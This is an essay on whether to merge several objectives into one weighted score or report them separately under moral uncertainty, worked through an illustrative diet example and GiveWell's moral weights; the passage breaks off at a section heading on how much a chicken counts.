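# One moral verdict or several separate scores: combining objectives under moral uncertainty

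## A diet judged on harm, health risk and effort

Ethics and decision theory both study choices that involve several objectives, meaning things a decision-maker wants more or less of for their own sake. A government planning a road, for example, may want fast journeys, low cost and little damage to woodland. The best option for one objective is seldom the best for the others, and people handle the conflict in two broad ways. Aggregation uses a rule to turn all the scores into one overall ranking. The most common rule multiplies each score by a weight, which sets how much of one objective to trade for another, and adds up the results. Separate presentation reports each objective on its own scale and leaves the overall ranking to whoever has to choose. A partial ranking falls between the two, ordering some pairs of options and leaving other pairs open.

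The weight given to an objective often expresses a moral judgement, such as how much an animal's suffering counts against a person's convenience. People disagree about these judgements, and many doubt their own. Choosing a diet is a useful example because most people face the choice and both the facts and the values are disputed.

### Three objectives and their curves

In *Dietary Choices*, Chris Popa (2026) proposed judging diets on three things to minimize: harm to others, health risk to oneself, and the effort of following the diet. Popa placed diets along a line from mostly animal-based to fully plant-based and drew a curve for each objective, showing its general shape without numerical values. The curves describe reasonably well-planned diets in high-income countries, somewhat better than what people typically manage but short of the best possible.

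The harm curve, which covers animal suffering, climate change, biodiversity loss, pollution, risks to public health and food insecurity, falls towards the plant-based end. It never reaches zero, because growing crops also kills animals and takes their habitat. Individual foods can differ greatly from this trend. Mussels and small oily fish, for example, may do less harm than many plants. Combining so many harms into one objective also hides conflicts between them. Pasture-raised beef may involve much less animal suffering than factory-farmed chicken, because the same amount of meat requires far fewer animals and they generally live better. But the beef may produce far more greenhouse gas, so giving each meat a single harm score requires weighing animal suffering against climate change.

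Health risk falls as people move away from diets heavy in animal foods, then rises again near the vegan end, where nutrients such as vitamin B12, iron and iodine are scarcer or harder to absorb. Effort is lowest around what people in a given place normally eat and rises in both directions. According to Popa, it rises faster towards plant-based diets, because people who give up animal foods have to replace them. Effort includes money, time, attention, social friction and lost enjoyment of food. The objectives overlap a little, because effort and health risk also affect harm. Time spent planning meals could have gone to another good cause, and few people copy a diet that looks difficult or unhealthy.

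Popa separates normative questions about these curves, which concern values, from empirical ones. Which objectives matter and how much weight each deserves are normative questions, while how each diet performs is an empirical one. For example, it is an empirical question how much inconvenience a vegan diet involves, even though how much a person ought to accept for a smaller environmental footprint is normative. Separating the questions lets people who choose different diets find out what they disagree about. Alistair Stewart, in a comment on Popa's essay, doubted that vegan eating takes more effort than a carnivore diet or carries as much health risk as a diet with meat at every meal. These are empirical objections, which he could raise even if he shared all of Popa's values. Popa replied that the curves were "highly contestable" and that readers should draw their own.

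Questions of fact and questions of value are not always easy to separate. Popa adds health risk at both ends of the range partly because researchers know little about the long-term effects of unusual diets. Whether ignorance should count as risk depends on how cautious to be, which no feeding trial can settle. The choice of objectives is also a value judgement, even in official work. *Investigations of a multi-objective diet optimization model*, by Schäfer, Boeing and colleagues (June 2026), describes a model that serves as the basis for German dietary guidelines. It also minimises three things: the burden of disease, environmental impact (greenhouse gases and land use), and distance from what Germans already eat, which stands in for cultural acceptability. The suffering of farm animals, which comes first in Popa's list of harms, is not among them, and more data about food would not show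 whether it should be.

### Four diets and three sets of weights

The scores in the following table are invented to show the effect of weights. They follow the general shape of Popa's curves but do not come from any study, and a reader may reasonably dispute any of them. A lower score is better, and the worst diet on each objective scores 100.

| Diet | Harm to others | Health risk | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
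| Predominantly animal-based | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Ordinary omnivorous | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Reduced-meat | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| Vegan | 10 | 60 | 100 |

The predominantly animal-based diet scores worse than the ordinary omnivorous diet on all three objectives. Decision theorists call an option dominated when some alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Anyone who accepts the scores and cares only about these three objectives can reject the predominantly animal-based diet without considering weights. Analysts do this routinely. In the procedure in the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), they enter each option's performance in a table, check the table for dominated options, and only then ask people about weights.

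Eliminating the animal-based diet depends on the scores, but not very sensitively. Popa thinks a well-planned diet of mostly animal foods carries less health risk than a well-planned vegan one, whereas the table ranks them the other way round. If the animal-based diet's health score were 50 instead of 100, the omnivorous diet, at 70, would no longer dominate it. The reduced-meat diet still would, because it scores 35, 40 and 40 on harm, health risk and effort, against 100, 50 and 50. With the rest of the table unchanged, the animal-based diet would avoid elimination only if its health score were below 40.

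No such shortcut exists for the other diets. The vegan diet does the least harm, the reduced-meat diet carries the least health risk and the omnivorous diet takes the least effort, so whoever picks one of them gives up something that another offers. Weights can decide the matter. If the weights add up to 1, the total cost of a diet is

total = (weight on harm × harm) + (weight on health × health risk) + (weight on effort × effort),

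and the diet with the lowest total wins. With equal weights the reduced-meat diet scores (35 + 40 + 40) ÷ 3, or about 38.3. The next table gives the totals for equal weights, for weights that favour harm and for weights that favour effort.

| Weights on harm, health risk, effort | Animal-based | Omnivorous | Reduced-meat | Vegan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 83.3 | 50.0 | **38.3** | 56.7 |
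| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 95 | 64 | 36 | **24** |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 70 | **34** | 39 | 74 |

Each set of weights produces a different winner from the same scores, so three people who agree on every fact about food could each recommend a different diet. The animal-based diet can never win under positive weights, because the omnivorous diet dominates it, scoring lower (which is better) in every column. The animal-based diet can still beat a diet that does not dominate it. When effort counts for most, it finishes ahead of the vegan diet, 70 to 74.

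### What kind of numbers these are

Adding up scores makes sense only if the numbers carry enough information. The usual classification of scales comes from S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which sorts them by how the numbers can be changed without losing anything they represent.

An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but any other numbers that rise in the same order would work as well. The step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Survey answers from 1 to 7 for "how strongly do you agree" are probably only ordinal too, since nobody has shown that moving from 5 to 6 takes the same change of opinion as moving from 6 to 7.

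On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful. In Celsius, the standard example, the gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30. Ratios are not meaningful, because the zero is a convention. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out. Calendar dates work the same way. One may multiply every number on an interval scale by a positive constant and add another constant, which is how Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit.

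A ratio scale also has a true zero. Length, weight and duration are measured on ratio scales, so a two-hour film is twice as long as a one-hour film. Only the unit can be changed, for example from inches to centimetres.

Ordinal scales are enough to find a dominated diet, because dominance depends only on the order within each column. A weighted total also depends on the size of the gaps. Suppose someone knew the order of the four diets on effort but had guessed the gaps. Scores of 10, 80, 90 and 100 for the omnivorous, reduced-meat, animal-based and vegan diets would fit that order as well as 10, 40, 50 and 100. With equal weights, however, using the first set instead of the second would raise the reduced-meat total from 38.3 to 51.7, and the omnivorous diet would win with 50. The winner would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice between two sets of numbers that are equally correct on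 an ordinal scale.

Interval scales are enough to prevent this. The totals do not need a true zero, because adding 20 points to every diet's harm score raises every total by the same amount and does not change the ranking. Without a true zero, though, the table does not support the claim that a vegan diet does a tenth of the harm of an animal-based one, which is a much stronger claim about ratios.

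Even with good interval scales, a weight applies only to the scale for which it was chosen. The Government Analysis Function's guide distinguishes global scales, whose range the analyst sets independently of the options, from local scales, whose limits come from the options themselves. The diet scores have a local upper limit, since 100 is the score of the worst diet on the list. If we delete the animal-based diet, which nobody was going to choose, and rescale the harm and health columns so that the worst remaining diet scores 100, the omnivorous diet goes from 70 to 100 on both. The reduced-meat diet goes to 50 on harm and about 57 on health risk. With the weights still at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the omnivorous total is 46 and the reduced-meat total is 45.4. The winner has changed, although no diet has become better or worse. The remedy is to fix the scale before choosing the weights, or to adjust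 the weights whenever the scale changes.

### Why a total may be less exact than it looks

The figure of 38.3 is an example of false precision, which means stating a result more exactly than the evidence or the value judgements behind it allow. The mathematician David Bailey (2014) notes that a buyer who sees a light bulb listed at 40 watts will presume it uses between 39 and 41. Readers will likewise tend to assume that 38.3 is accurate to a tenth of a point, though it is the average of three made-up numbers. Popa declined to merge the three curves into one partly for fear of false precision. Rounding 38.3 to 38 would still leave the reduced-meat diet in first place, and people may doubt that it belongs there for quite different reasons.

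First, the facts are uncertain. Researchers can rarely assign people to a diet for decades, so nutrition science relies on observing people who chose their own diets and who differ in many other ways. Schäfer and colleagues used two estimates of the disease that German eating habits cause, counted in disability-adjusted life years, which are years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The two estimates roughly agree for most kinds of food. But for eating too few nuts and seeds, one is about 75,000 years and the other about 428,000, and for eating too much red meat, the figures are about 328,000 and 82,000. Parts of the harm column are even less certain. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Popa's essay, thought that farming may affect soil animals much more than farmed animals, and did not know whether more farmland makes soil animals' lives better or worse.

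A modest scoring error is enough to change the result. With the weights that favour effort, lowering the reduced-meat diet's effort score from 40 to 30 reduces its total from 39 to 33, just below the omnivorous diet's 34. Better evidence can reduce this uncertainty, and in the meantime one can assign probabilities to the possible scores. But the evidence may not support any exact probability. Philosophers then often represent belief by a set of probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes. Each option then has a range of expected values instead of a single one.

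Someone who knew every fact about every diet might still hesitate between a weight of 0.8 on harm and a weight of 0.2, not knowing how much a hen's suffering should count against a tiresome hour in the kitchen. This is moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are true, as opposed to uncertainty about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do in either case, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Questions about animals often involve both kinds of uncertainty. Someone deciding whether to eat fish may be unsure whether fish feel pain, which is a factual question even if a hard one, and also how much that pain matters morally.

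Moral uncertainty does not always prevent a decision. Another of the book's characters, Jane, must choose between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy just as much. She finds it plausible that animal welfare has moral value, and also plausible that it has none. The risotto is better on the first view and no worse on the second, so it dominates the foie gras much as the omnivorous diet dominates the animal-based one, except that Jane is comparing options across moral views rather than objectives. If she liked foie gras far better, this argument would no longer apply, and she would have to consider how likely each view is and how much is at stake if it is true.

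Both of these doubts assume that a correct answer exists and that someone has failed to find it, but there may be no exactly correct weights. A person may be sure that a weight of 0.01 on harm is too low and 0.99 is too high, yet there may be no fact that makes 0.41 more correct than 0.42. Philosophers who hold a view of this kind often say that some pairs of options are incommensurable, meaning that neither option is better and the two are not equally good. MacAskill and colleagues also allow for moral theories that leave some pairs of options unranked.

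Someone torn evenly between the weights that emphasise harm and the weights that emphasise effort can average the two totals for each diet, provided that a point means the same under both. The reduced-meat diet then comes first with the lowest average, 37.5, while the omnivorous and vegan diets tie at 49, even though neither set of weights alone would have picked the reduced-meat diet. This calculation assumes that each set of weights has an even chance of being right, which can't be true if no exact weights are right.

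## The case for one score with stated weights

People who recommend a single score argue that anyone who chooses must eventually trade the objectives against each other, and should do it openly, with numbers that others can check. They seldom think they have found the exact weights. Whether their advice is good depends partly on whether adding up weighted scores is a sensible way to combine the objectives.

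### When scores can be added

The weighted totals for the four diets are an example of the additive model, which Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, describe as the standard way to evaluate options with several attributes. With n objectives, the value of an option is

value = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

Each v is the option's score on one objective, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. Each w is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The diet table scores drawbacks instead of benefits, so the lowest total is best there, but the arithmetic is the same. The model can be very large. Smith and Dyer mention a 1998 study for the US Air Force in which analysts judged 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes.

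Any score that is meant to match a person's preferences, additive or not, needs a ranking that is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for every pair of options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. It is transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate, and hot chocolate to tea. No scores can match these preferences, because tea would have to score higher than itself. Completeness is the more controversial requirement in ethics. Anyone who thinks that some options are incommensurable rejects it, so using an additive model means assuming that they are wrong.

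Adding scores also requires mutual preferential independence, a condition Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The trade-offs a person makes between some objectives must not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose someone whose health risk is 40 would accept 30 more points of effort to cut harm by 35 points. Under independence, they would accept the same exchange if their health risk were 90. But a person who is ill and has no energy for new recipes might well refuse it. With three or more objectives and a few technical assumptions, an additive score exists if and only if independence holds for every group of objectives.

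This condition is demanding. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) contrasts it with the much weaker assumption that more of a good thing is better whatever else is true. For example, buyers nearly always prefer higher quality, but how much they would pay for it may depend on how many items they are buying.

Moral reasons can fail the test too. In an example from Tucker (2022), *A Holist Balance Scale*, a promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but perhaps not if somebody extracted it by threats. Suppose that keeping the promise would take an hour, and that this is better than saving the hour if the promise was made freely but worse if it was forced. If we score promise-keeping, time and coercion separately and add the scores, coercion gets the same score whether the promise is kept or broken, so it cancels out. The comparison then depends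 only on whether keeping a promise is worth more than an hour, and fixed weights give the same answer whether or not the promise was forced.

Tucker nevertheless defends adding. He thinks context determines how much each reason weighs before the weights are added. Coercion reduces the promise's weight to zero but doesn't change the hour's weight. He treats diminishing returns the same way. If helping Bert alone counts for 10 units, helping Ernie alone counts for 10, and helping both counts for 18, then each benefit weighs 9 when the other is also available. Tucker also insists on counting everything only once. The fact that shooting someone would cause pain and the fact that it would cause severe pain are both reasons not to shoot, but adding their weights would count some of the same pain twice.

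I would put the cost of this defence as follows, in the terms of a spreadsheet.

A table with one fixed weight per column can't represent weights that change with context, so an analyst has to identify the interaction beforehand and redefine the objective, for example by scoring only promises made freely. This works for known exceptions such as coercion, but it doesn't reveal exceptions that nobody has thought of.

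Other rules combine objectives without adding them. Health economists multiply the length of a life by its quality to get quality-adjusted life years. Morton points out that extending a life by no time has no value, however good the person's health would have been. An additive score would still include points for the good health.

A threshold rule rejects every option that falls short on some objective. Someone who refuses any diet with a health risk above 50 must choose the reduced-meat diet, because the other three exceed the limit. Strict priority ranks options on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. If harm comes first, the vegan diet wins, and it would still win if it did only one point less harm than the reduced-meat diet. Neither rule requires people to state a rate of exchange, but both can be hard to accept in extreme cases. The threshold rule accepts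 a health risk of 49 but rejects 51, and it treats 51 and 100 alike. Strict priority would require any amount of effort for the smallest reduction in harm.

Even where independence holds, analysts can get the scores wrong. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a term for consumption. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so an additive model can reproduce this person's ranking if the scores are logarithms. But an analyst will probably ask which quality of life lies halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, and the person will naturally answer 0.6. The additive model requires about 0.45, because the person would give up 40 out of 50 years to rise from 0.2 to 0.45 and the same number to rise from 0.45 to 1. A model built on the answer 0.6 may rank some lives in the wrong order.

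Scoring each objective on its own, as in the diet table, therefore assumes that people can judge how strongly they prefer one level to another, and that these judgements add up across objectives. Smith and Dyer found that many published applications never mention this assumption. Some economists doubt that the assumption means much. Mark Machina, whom Smith and Dyer cite, wrote that if someone asked him to compare the strengths of two preferences, he would ask what the question meant.

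### What a weight measures

In the additive model, a weight is a rate of exchange that depends on the range of the scale, not a measure of how important an objective is in general. If the worst level scores 0 and the best scores 1, the weight is the value of moving from the worst level to the best. So when all the diets on a list carry nearly the same health risk, health should get a small weight, even from someone who values health above everything else.

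This is why deleting the animal-based diet and rescaling the columns changed the winner earlier. The winner also changes with weights of 0.2 for harm, 0.25 for health risk and 0.55 for effort. With all four diets on the list, the omnivorous diet beats the reduced-meat diet 37 to 39. After the deletion, with the same weights, the reduced-meat diet wins 46.3 to 50.5.

Rescaling multiplies the remaining harm and health scores by 100/70. If the weights stay at 0.2 and 0.25, harm and health risk count for about 43 per cent more against effort than before, although nobody decided that they should.

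In swing weighting, the analyst avoids this by asking about the ranges directly. The analyst describes an imaginary diet with the worst score on every objective and asks which objective the person would most like to improve to the best score on the list. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the person rates the other swings against it. With all four diets on the list, the swings run from 100 to 10 on harm, 100 to 40 on health risk and 100 to 10 on effort. At the rates of exchange above, these are worth 18, 15 and 49.5, so the person would give effort 100 points, harm about 36 and health about 30. The harm swing gets more points than the health swing, even though a single point of harm has the lower weight, because the diets differ by 90 points on harm and only 60 on health risk.

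Without the animal-based diet, the harm swing shrinks to 60 of the original points and the health swing to 30. If asked again, the same person would give effort 100 points, harm about 24 and health about 15. These lower ratings exactly offset the stretching of the scales.

| Method | Omnivorous | Reduced-meat | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four diets, weights 0.2, 0.25, 0.55 | 37 | 39 | Omnivorous |
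| Animal-based diet deleted, scales stretched, same weights | 50.5 | 46.3 | Reduced-meat |
| Animal-based diet deleted, new swing weights | 28.3 | 31.2 | Omnivorous |

In the last row, the best remaining diet scores 0 and the worst scores 100 on each scale, and the swing ratings are converted to weights of about 0.17, 0.11 and 0.72. The method works only if people attend to the ranges when they answer, and psychologists have tested in experiments whether they do.

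### Do choices already imply weights?

Supporters of explicit weights often start from the fact that someone has to choose anyway. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025), a blog post by a nonprofit that looks for highly cost-effective charities, describes a donor with $10,000. On GiveWell's very rough estimates, the money could double the consumption of around 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot (a deformity that causes pain and difficulty walking) for eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Declining to compare these outcomes will not help any of the children. But the donor could choose by instinct or split the money three ways, so having to choose does not by itself require a score.

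A more ambitious argument is that the donor will use weights in any case. IDinsight, a research organisation that GiveWell hired, says in its report *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* that everyone who allocates limited resources across programmes already assigns values to lives, health and income, "just not explicitly". If so, the donor can only choose whether to make the weights visible.

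A single decision reveals very little about those weights, though. If the donor picks the malaria programme over the cash, we can infer that they value preventing two deaths more than 15 doublings of consumption, so preventing one death is worth more than 7.5 doublings to them. That is consistent with a weight of 8, 100 or 10,000. Someone who picks the omnivorous diet could have the weights 0.2, 0.25 and 0.55, or 0.4, 0.02 and 0.58, which put twice as much weight on harm and almost none on health.

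More choices narrow the range. If the donor later passes up a chance to prevent one death in order to double the consumption of 200 people, the weight on a death must lie between 7.5 and 200. A long record of choices could determine the weight quite closely if the person's preferences fit the additive model. No finite weight fits someone who follows a strict priority rule, and there may be no weights at all that fit someone who chooses inconsistently. Choices also reflect beliefs about facts. A person may avoid a vegan diet because they overestimate its health risk, and an observer who did not know this would infer the wrong weight on health. Mark Laichena, commenting on GiveWell's post, suggested checking its weights against how poor households and their governments spend money, but acknowledged that poor information and corruption might distort the results.

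Tucker recommends a similar inference in ethics. He would identify which acts are permissible and then work backwards to the weights the reasons must have. He compares this to ordinary scientific method, in which researchers fit a theory to observations and then apply it to new cases. The comparison is fair as long as new cases can count against the weights. If people can explain away every awkward verdict by citing a change of context, the weights only restate judgements they had already made.

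So the claim that everyone already uses weights is too strong. A person's choices set limits on their weights, but often loose ones. A better argument for stating weights is consistency. Suppose a foundation has two departments. In the first, a grant can either prevent one death or double 20 people's incomes for a year, and the department chooses the incomes. In the second, a grant can either prevent one death or double 200 people's incomes for a year, and the department chooses to prevent the death. Together they prevent one death and double 20 incomes. If each had made the opposite choice, they would have prevented one death and doubled 200 incomes for the same money. If both departments had applied the same weight, even a badly chosen one, they could not have ended up with the worse combination.

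Stating a weight also lets outsiders object to it more specifically than they could if the funder decided case by case in private. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* used people's own reports of happiness and life satisfaction to offer an alternative to two of GiveWell's values. Angelo Tomedi, a physician who commented on GiveWell's post, thought the value it places on a child's life leaves out the parents' grief, which he had seen last for many years. GiveWell replied that survey respondents might already have taken grief into account, but that this was hard to know.

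### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell's weights affect a great deal of money. GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes in its 2025 reporting year (GiveWell, 2026). The funder Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures have since committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

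In 2008, GiveWell listed outcomes such as life-years saved and cases of extreme suffering prevented instead of using a single score. It hoped to find the best programmes under several definitions of value, and preferred to leave the major judgements to donors. According to the history on its moral weights page (GiveWell, 2025), it later moved to a rough "lives saved equivalent", and by 2017 it was asking its staff for their own weights and combining the results. In early 2019, the combined weights were 48 units for preventing a child's death and 85 for preventing an adult's, where one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

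The staff knew the programmes well but had limited insight into recipients' lives, and the weights could shift when staff changed. GiveWell therefore paid for a survey of 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya, which IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes. The respondents valued preventing deaths more highly, relative to income, than GiveWell's staff had. They also valued young children's lives well above adults', whereas the staff had valued adults' lives more. GiveWell combined the survey with its earlier work and settled on 100 units for preventing the death of either a young child or an adult. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages, and used their answers to adjust that figure for age.

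| Outcome | Units of value |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Preventing a year of healthy life lost to disability | 2.3 |
| Preventing a lifetime of disability from clubfoot | 30 |
| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Preventing the death of a 40-year-old | 86 |
| Preventing the death of a five-year-old | 134 |

GiveWell's researchers estimate a programme's value by multiplying each outcome by its weight and adding the results. In a simplified example on the moral weights page, preventing the deaths of 100 one-year-olds, at 127 units each, produces 12,700 units. Treating 100 children with clubfoot in both feet produces about 2,725 units (100 cases × a severity of 0.237 × 50 years × 2.3 units). The researchers then divide the total by cost and compare the result with a benchmark of about 0.003 units per dollar, roughly what it takes to double the consumption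 of someone living on $2.15 a day. Since May 2026, GiveWell (2026) has generally required programmes to score at least six times the benchmark. On these figures, a programme whose only benefit was to save one-year-olds would qualify if it cost less than about $7,000 per life.

With the same weights, the donor's $10,000 would be worth 15 units if it doubled 15 people's consumption, 240 if it corrected clubfoot for eight children, and about 254 if it prevented two malaria deaths among children between one and four. Cash scores far lower, although the estimate of 15 people leaves out any benefits to health or the local economy. The other two are so close that raising the clubfoot weight from 30 to 32 would reverse their order. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough", and where programmes score similarly it relies heavily on other evidence, such as an organisation's track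 record. It uses the total mainly to detect large differences, which reduces the danger of false precision.

The surveys raise a more basic difficulty. When IDinsight tested improved methods in 2025, about a quarter of its Kenyan respondents said they would not give up saving one more child's life for any number of extra cash transfers. The 2019 survey found much the same. Taken literally, these answers give life strict priority over income, which no finite weight can represent. The respondents may instead have been refusing to put a price on a life in a hypothetical question. Many cited moral duties, which fits the literal reading better, but IDinsight does not claim to have settled the matter. GiveWell's ratio of about 100 to 1 is therefore a compromise, and some of the people surveyed would reject any ratio.

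GiveWell is openly dissatisfied with its weights. It says its approach grew out of ad hoc projects without a clear rationale, and that the weights cover only consumption, death and ill health, leaving out outcomes such as autonomy. In GiveWell's May 2026 podcast *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, chief executive Elie Hassenfeld said that questions about the weights have no clear true answers and that he did not think GiveWell was especially well placed to find them. He added that the weights still play a major role in its choice between health and income programmes.

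GiveWell responded to that disagreement in its most recent revision. In September 2025, it announced that it would judge programmes to raise incomes by a second set of weights, which count income gains double (GiveWell 2025). Under these weights, preventing a death is worth about 50 doublings of consumption instead of about 100. GiveWell set aside up to $10 million for such programmes in the first year, less than 3 per cent of what it had directed in 2024, and kept the standard weights for health. It explained that some of its donors, staff and intended beneficiaries care more about income than the standard weights reflect.

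GiveWell uses two rates of exchange, so it has a milder version of the problem faced by the foundation with two departments. One grant might double 60 incomes with money that could have prevented a death, while another prevents a death with money that could have doubled 90 incomes. Swapping the two grants would double 30 more incomes and prevent the same number of deaths. The possible loss is limited because the two rates differ only by a factor of two and the second budget is small. In return, GiveWell gives some influence to a moral view that would almost always have lost out under a single set of weights.

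## The case for one verdict across rival moral theories

GiveWell's two sets of weights reflect a disagreement between people, but one person can also be unsure which of two sets is right. Suppose someone thinks the weights favouring harm (0.8, 0.1 and 0.1) and the weights favouring effort (0.2, 0.2 and 0.6) are equally likely to be right. Each set then works like a small moral theory, and the person has to choose one diet without knowing whether the harm view or the effort view is true.

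### Weighting theories by how likely they are

MacAskill and colleagues argue that such a person should choose in much the same way as someone who is unsure about facts. They start with each option's choiceworthiness, or how strongly a moral theory favours it. The person multiplies this score by their credence in the theory, which is their confidence that it is true on a scale from 0 to 1. They do the same for every theory and add the results:

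expected choiceworthiness of A = P(T₁) × C₁(A) + P(T₂) × C₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ) × Cₙ(A).

P(T₁) is the credence in the first theory, and C₁(A) is option A's score on that theory. The person should choose the option with the highest total.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give money away. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which donating to the charity Malaria Consortium scores 1,000 and helping close relatives scores 10. They have a credence of 0.6 in a theory that puts family first, on which the same options score 40 and 60. The expected choiceworthiness of donating is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and that of helping the family is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. Far more is at stake if the impartial theory is true, so the winner should donate even though they think the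 family probably has the better claim.

People already reason like this about facts. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli imagines a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, and a million-dollar device that could deflect it. We should obviously build the device, even though we would almost certainly be wasting the money. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat moral claims differently. Even if a basic moral claim is either necessarily true or necessarily false, we can be uncertain which it is, just as we can in mathematics. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of pi should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7.

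MacAskill and colleagues also describe Sophie, who is sure that she should not eat any animal that is a person, but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether she is missing a fact about what chickens experience or a moral truth about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty required different rules, she might have to work out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which they find bizarre.

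Many people would still hesitate to say that utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much wellbeing as possible, has a 35 per cent chance of being true. Sepielli replies that the probabilities can be imprecise. He is more concerned about whose probabilities count, because a Nazi's great confidence in his moral views would not excuse what he did. Sepielli therefore thinks the probabilities should reflect how well grounded a person's confidence is. MacAskill and colleagues leave this question open, and their formula works with either actual or well-grounded confidence.

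### The exchange rate between two views

The lottery winner's calculation assumes that a point on the impartial theory is worth the same as a point on the family theory. But these scores are on interval scales at best, so we can multiply all of one theory's scores by the same positive number without changing what the theory implies. If we divide the impartial scores by 100, they become 10 and 0.1. Donating now totals 28 and helping the family about 36, so the winner should help the family. Makins calls this the Scale Problem, and points out that the theories themselves don't determine how to match their scales.

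The first section's average of the two diet totals relied on the same assumption. To drop it, we can multiply the harm view's costs by an exchange rate k, the number of effort-view points that one harm-view point is worth. At equal credence, the expected costs are:

omnivorous = (64k + 34) ÷ 2

reduced-meat = (36k + 39) ÷ 2

vegan = (24k + 74) ÷ 2

The omnivorous diet beats the reduced-meat diet when 28k is less than 5, that is, when k is below about 0.18. The vegan diet beats the reduced-meat diet when 12k is more than 35, or k is above about 2.9. Between those values of k, the reduced-meat diet wins. The animal-based diet loses to the omnivorous diet whatever k is.

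| Exchange rate k | Omnivorous | Reduced-meat | Vegan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **20.2** | 21.3 | 38.2 |
| 1 | 49 | **37.5** | 49 |
| 5 | 177 | 109.5 | **97** |

The winner depends on k multiplied by the odds of the harm view, so doubling k has the same effect as doubling the odds. The odds are 1 at equal credence and 1 to 9 for someone who is 90 per cent sure of the effort view, in which case the vegan diet wins only if k is above about 26. Being unsure of one's exact credence may matter less than it seems, because moving from 40 to 60 per cent confidence in the harm view multiplies the odds by only 2.25, whereas reasonable ways of choosing k can give values that differ by a much larger factor.

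### Looking for a value that both theories share

One way to find the exchange rate is to look for something that is equally valuable on both theories. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, describes Clara, who is certain that pleasure matters but unsure whether beauty does too. She can measure pleasure in units called hedons. On the theory that includes beauty, some amount of beauty is worth exactly one hedon, and Tarsney calls that amount an aestheton. If p is Clara's credence that only pleasure matters, the expected value of an option is

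hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons.

No arbitrary choice of scale enters the formula, because a hedon is worth the same whichever theory is true.

The two diet views share three objectives, and the factor k that rescales the harm view to match the effort view depends on which objective is used. A point of harm has a weight of 0.8 on the harm view and 0.2 on the effort view. If harm is equally bad on both, then 0.8k = 0.2 and k is 0.25. Matching the weights on health risk or effort gives a different k.

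| Assumed to be equally bad on both views | k | Winning diet |
|---|---|---|
| A point of harm | 0.25 | Reduced-meat |
| A point of health risk | 2 | Reduced-meat |
| A point of effort | 6 | Vegan |

The largest of these rates is 24 times the smallest. But the choice need not be arbitrary, because the rows describe people with different doubts. Someone who knows how bad a tiresome hour in the kitchen is, but is unsure whether a hen's suffering is trivial or terrible, should hold effort fixed and choose the vegan diet, because the harm view then makes harm 24 times as bad. Someone who knows how bad the suffering is, but is unsure how much their own convenience matters, should hold harm fixed and choose the reduced-meat diet. The original weights, which add up to 1 on each view, do not distinguish these two people.

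Tarsney does not think this method always works. Clara might believe that only pleasure has value if moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks, but that beauty also has value if morality depends on human attitudes. The two theories would then involve different kinds of value, and she would have no obvious reason to think a hedon is worth the same on both.

Even a judgement that two theories share may not give a consistent exchange rate between them. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On both theories, saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so we might assume that saving one such person has the same value on each. Suppose a drug gives a person nine more years, and the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old,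 the gain is 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian point is worth 9 utilitarian points. For a 64-year-old, the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, so one point is worth about 16.5, and the exchange rate therefore depends on whom we imagine saving.

### How much a chicken counts

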